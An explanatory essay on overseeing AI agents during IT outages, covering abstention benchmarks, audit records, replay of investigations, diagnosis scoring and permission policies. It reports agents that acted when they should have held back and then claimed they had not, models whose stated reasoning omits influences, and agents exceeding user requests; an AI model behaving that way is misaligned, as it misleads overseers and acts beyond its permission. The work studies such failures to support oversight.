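Agents are not yet good at recognising when to stop. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of everyday tasks, such as booking travel and managing files. One task in each pair is safe to carry out, and the other contains a reason to hold back. A model passes only if it handles both correctly, so always acting or always refusing scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. Conflicting evidence was the hardest reason to recognise, and models averaged 28% on it. In 74% of the cases where the reason emerged during the task and the agent failed to stop, the agent had already received that information. Newer models may do better, but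 conflicting evidence is common in an outage.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes two designs that give power grid operators more time. In one, an assistant alerts the operator in advance when its confidence in an action is low. The other, GridOptions, already runs in a control room, where it plans up to 24 hours ahead for overloaded lines. It presents several plans with evidence for and against each, so operators compare options instead of accepting or rejecting a single one. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that GridOptions still needs a measure of its own uncertainty.

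### What an auditor needs

Some mistakes will get past any approver, and the company then has to find out what went wrong. EU law mostly doesn't specify what the logs must contain. After the Tuesday outage, an auditor would need at least the following.

| Record | What the auditor can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Whether the model had changed since the shop last tested it |
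| Full prompt, including old tickets and procedures | Whether last week's ticket had already blamed the database |
| Every query, with the data as returned at the time | Whether the agent looked for recent releases |
| Alternatives, and why the agent rejected them | Whether it considered the checkout service |
| Approver, and what the approver saw | Whether the engineer knew about the missing check |
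| Command that ran, and its outcome | Whether the restart helped, and for how long |

The audit record needs to include the data that the agent's queries returned, because stored telemetry changes. Some log lines arrive late, and many companies reduce old metrics to hourly averages. An auditor who reruns a query a month later may see a smooth line where the agent's query returned a spike.

*OOM-RL II* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes an investigation that failed because such records were incomplete. A live share-trading system, which AI agents had helped to build under human direction, performed poorly for part of 2026 and then recovered strongly. The software and its settings changed during the same period, and the records did not fully link recommendations to the versions that produced them. The researchers could not identify one technical cause. Nor could they establish that a single unchanged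 model had been running, so the poor results cannot safely be attributed to a temporary change in the market.

They also advise recording each recommendation separately from the action taken, because the operator sometimes had to buy different shares from those recommended. Similarly, an on-call engineer may edit a command before running it. If the record contains only the agent's version, an auditor could blame or credit the agent for the engineer's edit.

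The model's stated reasoning belongs in the record, but it can leave out what influenced the answer and misstate what the agent did. Liu and colleagues found that in 115 of about 4,500 tests in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed that it had not. A reviewer can catch such a false claim by checking the list of commands.

An auditor can also replay an investigation by giving the saved prompt and data to the same model, ideally several times. Repeating the runs without one item can reveal an influence that the model's stated reasoning omits. If the model identifies the database as the cause in nine of ten runs with last week's ticket and in three of ten without it, the ticket probably affected the answer.

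The saved data covers only the queries that the agent originally sent, so a replay that takes a different path may need data that nobody kept. The provider may also have withdrawn the model. Even a perfect replay tests only the agent and can't establish whether the shop would have recovered sooner if the engineer had blocked retries. Liu and Chen make the same point about their trading system, where knowing which version made a recommendation doesn't show whether another version would have avoided the loss.

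### Which parts of the record matter most

Keeping complete records is expensive and may expose customers' data, so companies often remove parts of them. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) tested how much an investigator can still learn from what remains. It studied failures of AI agents, not outage telemetry.

The dataset contains 312 generated records of agents updating a ticket, document or order, and 216 of them include a fault. In a faulty run, one of nine components chooses a valid reference to the wrong item. The later steps then work properly on that item, and only a final check finds the mistake. The same kind of error would occur in the shop if an agent looked up "the standby database" and picked last year's copy. Every later command could succeed, so the error would not be visible in the command log.

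Zhu and Pu divided the contents of each record into seven kinds: who acted, what they chose, the reference list behind the choice, the links between steps, the tools' inputs and results, the expected and actual values in the final check, and error messages. They hid some of these and asked five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to find the step where the fault began.

| What the record contained | Faults traced to the right step, by model |
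|---|---|
| All seven kinds | 40–100% |
| All except what the components chose | 0% |
| All except the reference list | 9–66% |
| All except tool inputs and results | 81–100% |
| Only who acted, what they chose, the reference list and the final check | 86–100% |
| The same without who acted | 6–62% |

A smaller record can therefore be nearly as useful as a full one if it contains the right parts. Extra detail about later steps may make the original mistake harder for a model to find. The researchers also tested a basic record limited to general fields that fit the OpenTelemetry format. The models still detected almost every failure but traced at most 0.5% of them to the right step, nearly always picking the step that updated the wrong item instead.

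The 0% in the table is largely a result of the test's design. The faulty records come in pairs that differ only in which component made the wrong choice, so hiding the choices makes the two records identical. An auditor of real failures might find other clues, but might struggle even with a complete record. On 218 records of failures in existing agent systems, the five models found the decisive step in only 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when given the full content, and in none without it.

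The identical pairs also tested abstention, because the only justified answer is that the evidence is insufficient. With sparse records, none of the models named a single origin. With detailed but equally ambiguous records, Claude Opus 5 named one in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and the other two models in every case. Instructing the models to rule out other origins first lowered the rate to 0% for Claude Opus 5, 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but did not change it for the other two. The instruction also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's abstention rate from 24.3% to 34.0% when the record did contain the answer.

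### A diagnosis that includes its alternatives

During an investigation, the system in *JustDiag!* produces much of the record an auditor would need. It normally starts with two to four possible causes and breaks each one into claims. Specialised agents then judge whether the evidence supports a claim, contradicts it or is insufficient. Each judgement is weighted by multiplying the agent's confidence by the claim's priority (1.5, 1 or 0.75). A cause's score is the total support for its claims minus the total contradiction. For example, support for a high-priority claim with a confidence of 0.8 adds 1.2, and a contradiction of a medium-priority claim with a confidence of 0.9 subtracts 0.9, giving a score of 0.3.

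The score ranks the causes but is not a probability. Repeated judgements add up, so a cause can score higher partly because the agents examined it more often. The system reports its best explanation along with the remaining alternatives, conflicting findings, missing evidence and suggested checks. It then marks the case as resolved, provisionally resolved, stalled or in need of more evidence.

The system was tested on 66 real incidents from a very large data centre. GPT-5.4 scored the results, using accounts by the site's engineers as a guide. The final diagnoses scored 57.7 out of 100, compared with 51.0 for the same system without these steps. That difference is uncertain because scores varied between incidents, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The records scored 50.5, compared with 44.0 without the steps, and the average investigation took 457 seconds instead of 316.

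In one incident, a flood of connections overwhelmed a machine and slowed its storage. The simpler system identified the disk as the cause and marked the case as resolved. The full system scored the flood of connections higher, at 67.27 against −15.00 for storage, but marked the case as stalled because one finding conflicted with this explanation and one check was missing. An engineer who read that report would know what to check next.

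In another incident, the full system marked the case as resolved, with no major conflicts, and gave disk writes as the cause. The engineers attributed the incident to a burst of incoming traffic, which was not among the system's three candidate causes. The system marked 61 of the 66 cases as resolved, but an average score of 57.7 suggests that many of those diagnoses were incomplete or wrong. An operator shouldn't treat "resolved" as permission to act, but the list of candidates at least gives a reviewer a chance to notice a missing cause.

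### When approval takes too long

Customers can't pay while an engineer reads the evidence, so whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how much a mistake would prolong the outage. Suppose approval takes six minutes, the agent is wrong 22% of the time, and a wrong switch to the standby database adds two hours. Without approval, mistakes add an average of 0.22 × 120 ≈ 26 minutes per incident. A reviewer who catches half of them saves 13 minutes, more than the six that approval takes. One who catches only 13.6%, like the average tester, saves less than four, so a hurried approval would lengthen the outage on average.

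For a restart that wastes one minute when it is wrong, even a perfect reviewer would save only 13 seconds on average, so it makes more sense to approve such actions in advance. The shop could let its agent restart one copy of checkout, or limit retries for ten minutes, without asking anyone. The program that runs the command should enforce limits on these actions, because ten restarts in a row can add up to an outage even if each is harmless alone. It could save the logs, allow one attempt, and call the engineer if errors haven't fallen within two minutes.

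Rules set in advance save time only if they settle whether an action is allowed. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another set rules beforehand ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. A third group relied on an automated reviewer.

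The people who set rules chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They got about 11 requests instead of 18, but let through about 60% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% for those who approved everything separately. Of the 148 excessive actions that went through under the rules, 133 were ones the person was asked about and approved. Yan compared whole designs, so the experiment can't isolate why the rules did worse. An operations team knows its systems better and can write firmer rules, but it may be tempted to choose "ask" whenever a decision is difficult.

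When actions are approved in advance, somebody still has to check the agent's work, but can do it the next morning. A reviewer could read the records of every failed attempt and a random sample of the successful ones. Counting how often the agent uses each action also helps. If it has added disk space three times in a month, each record may look fine by itself, but the repetition is a good reason to look for a cause such as the broken backup job.
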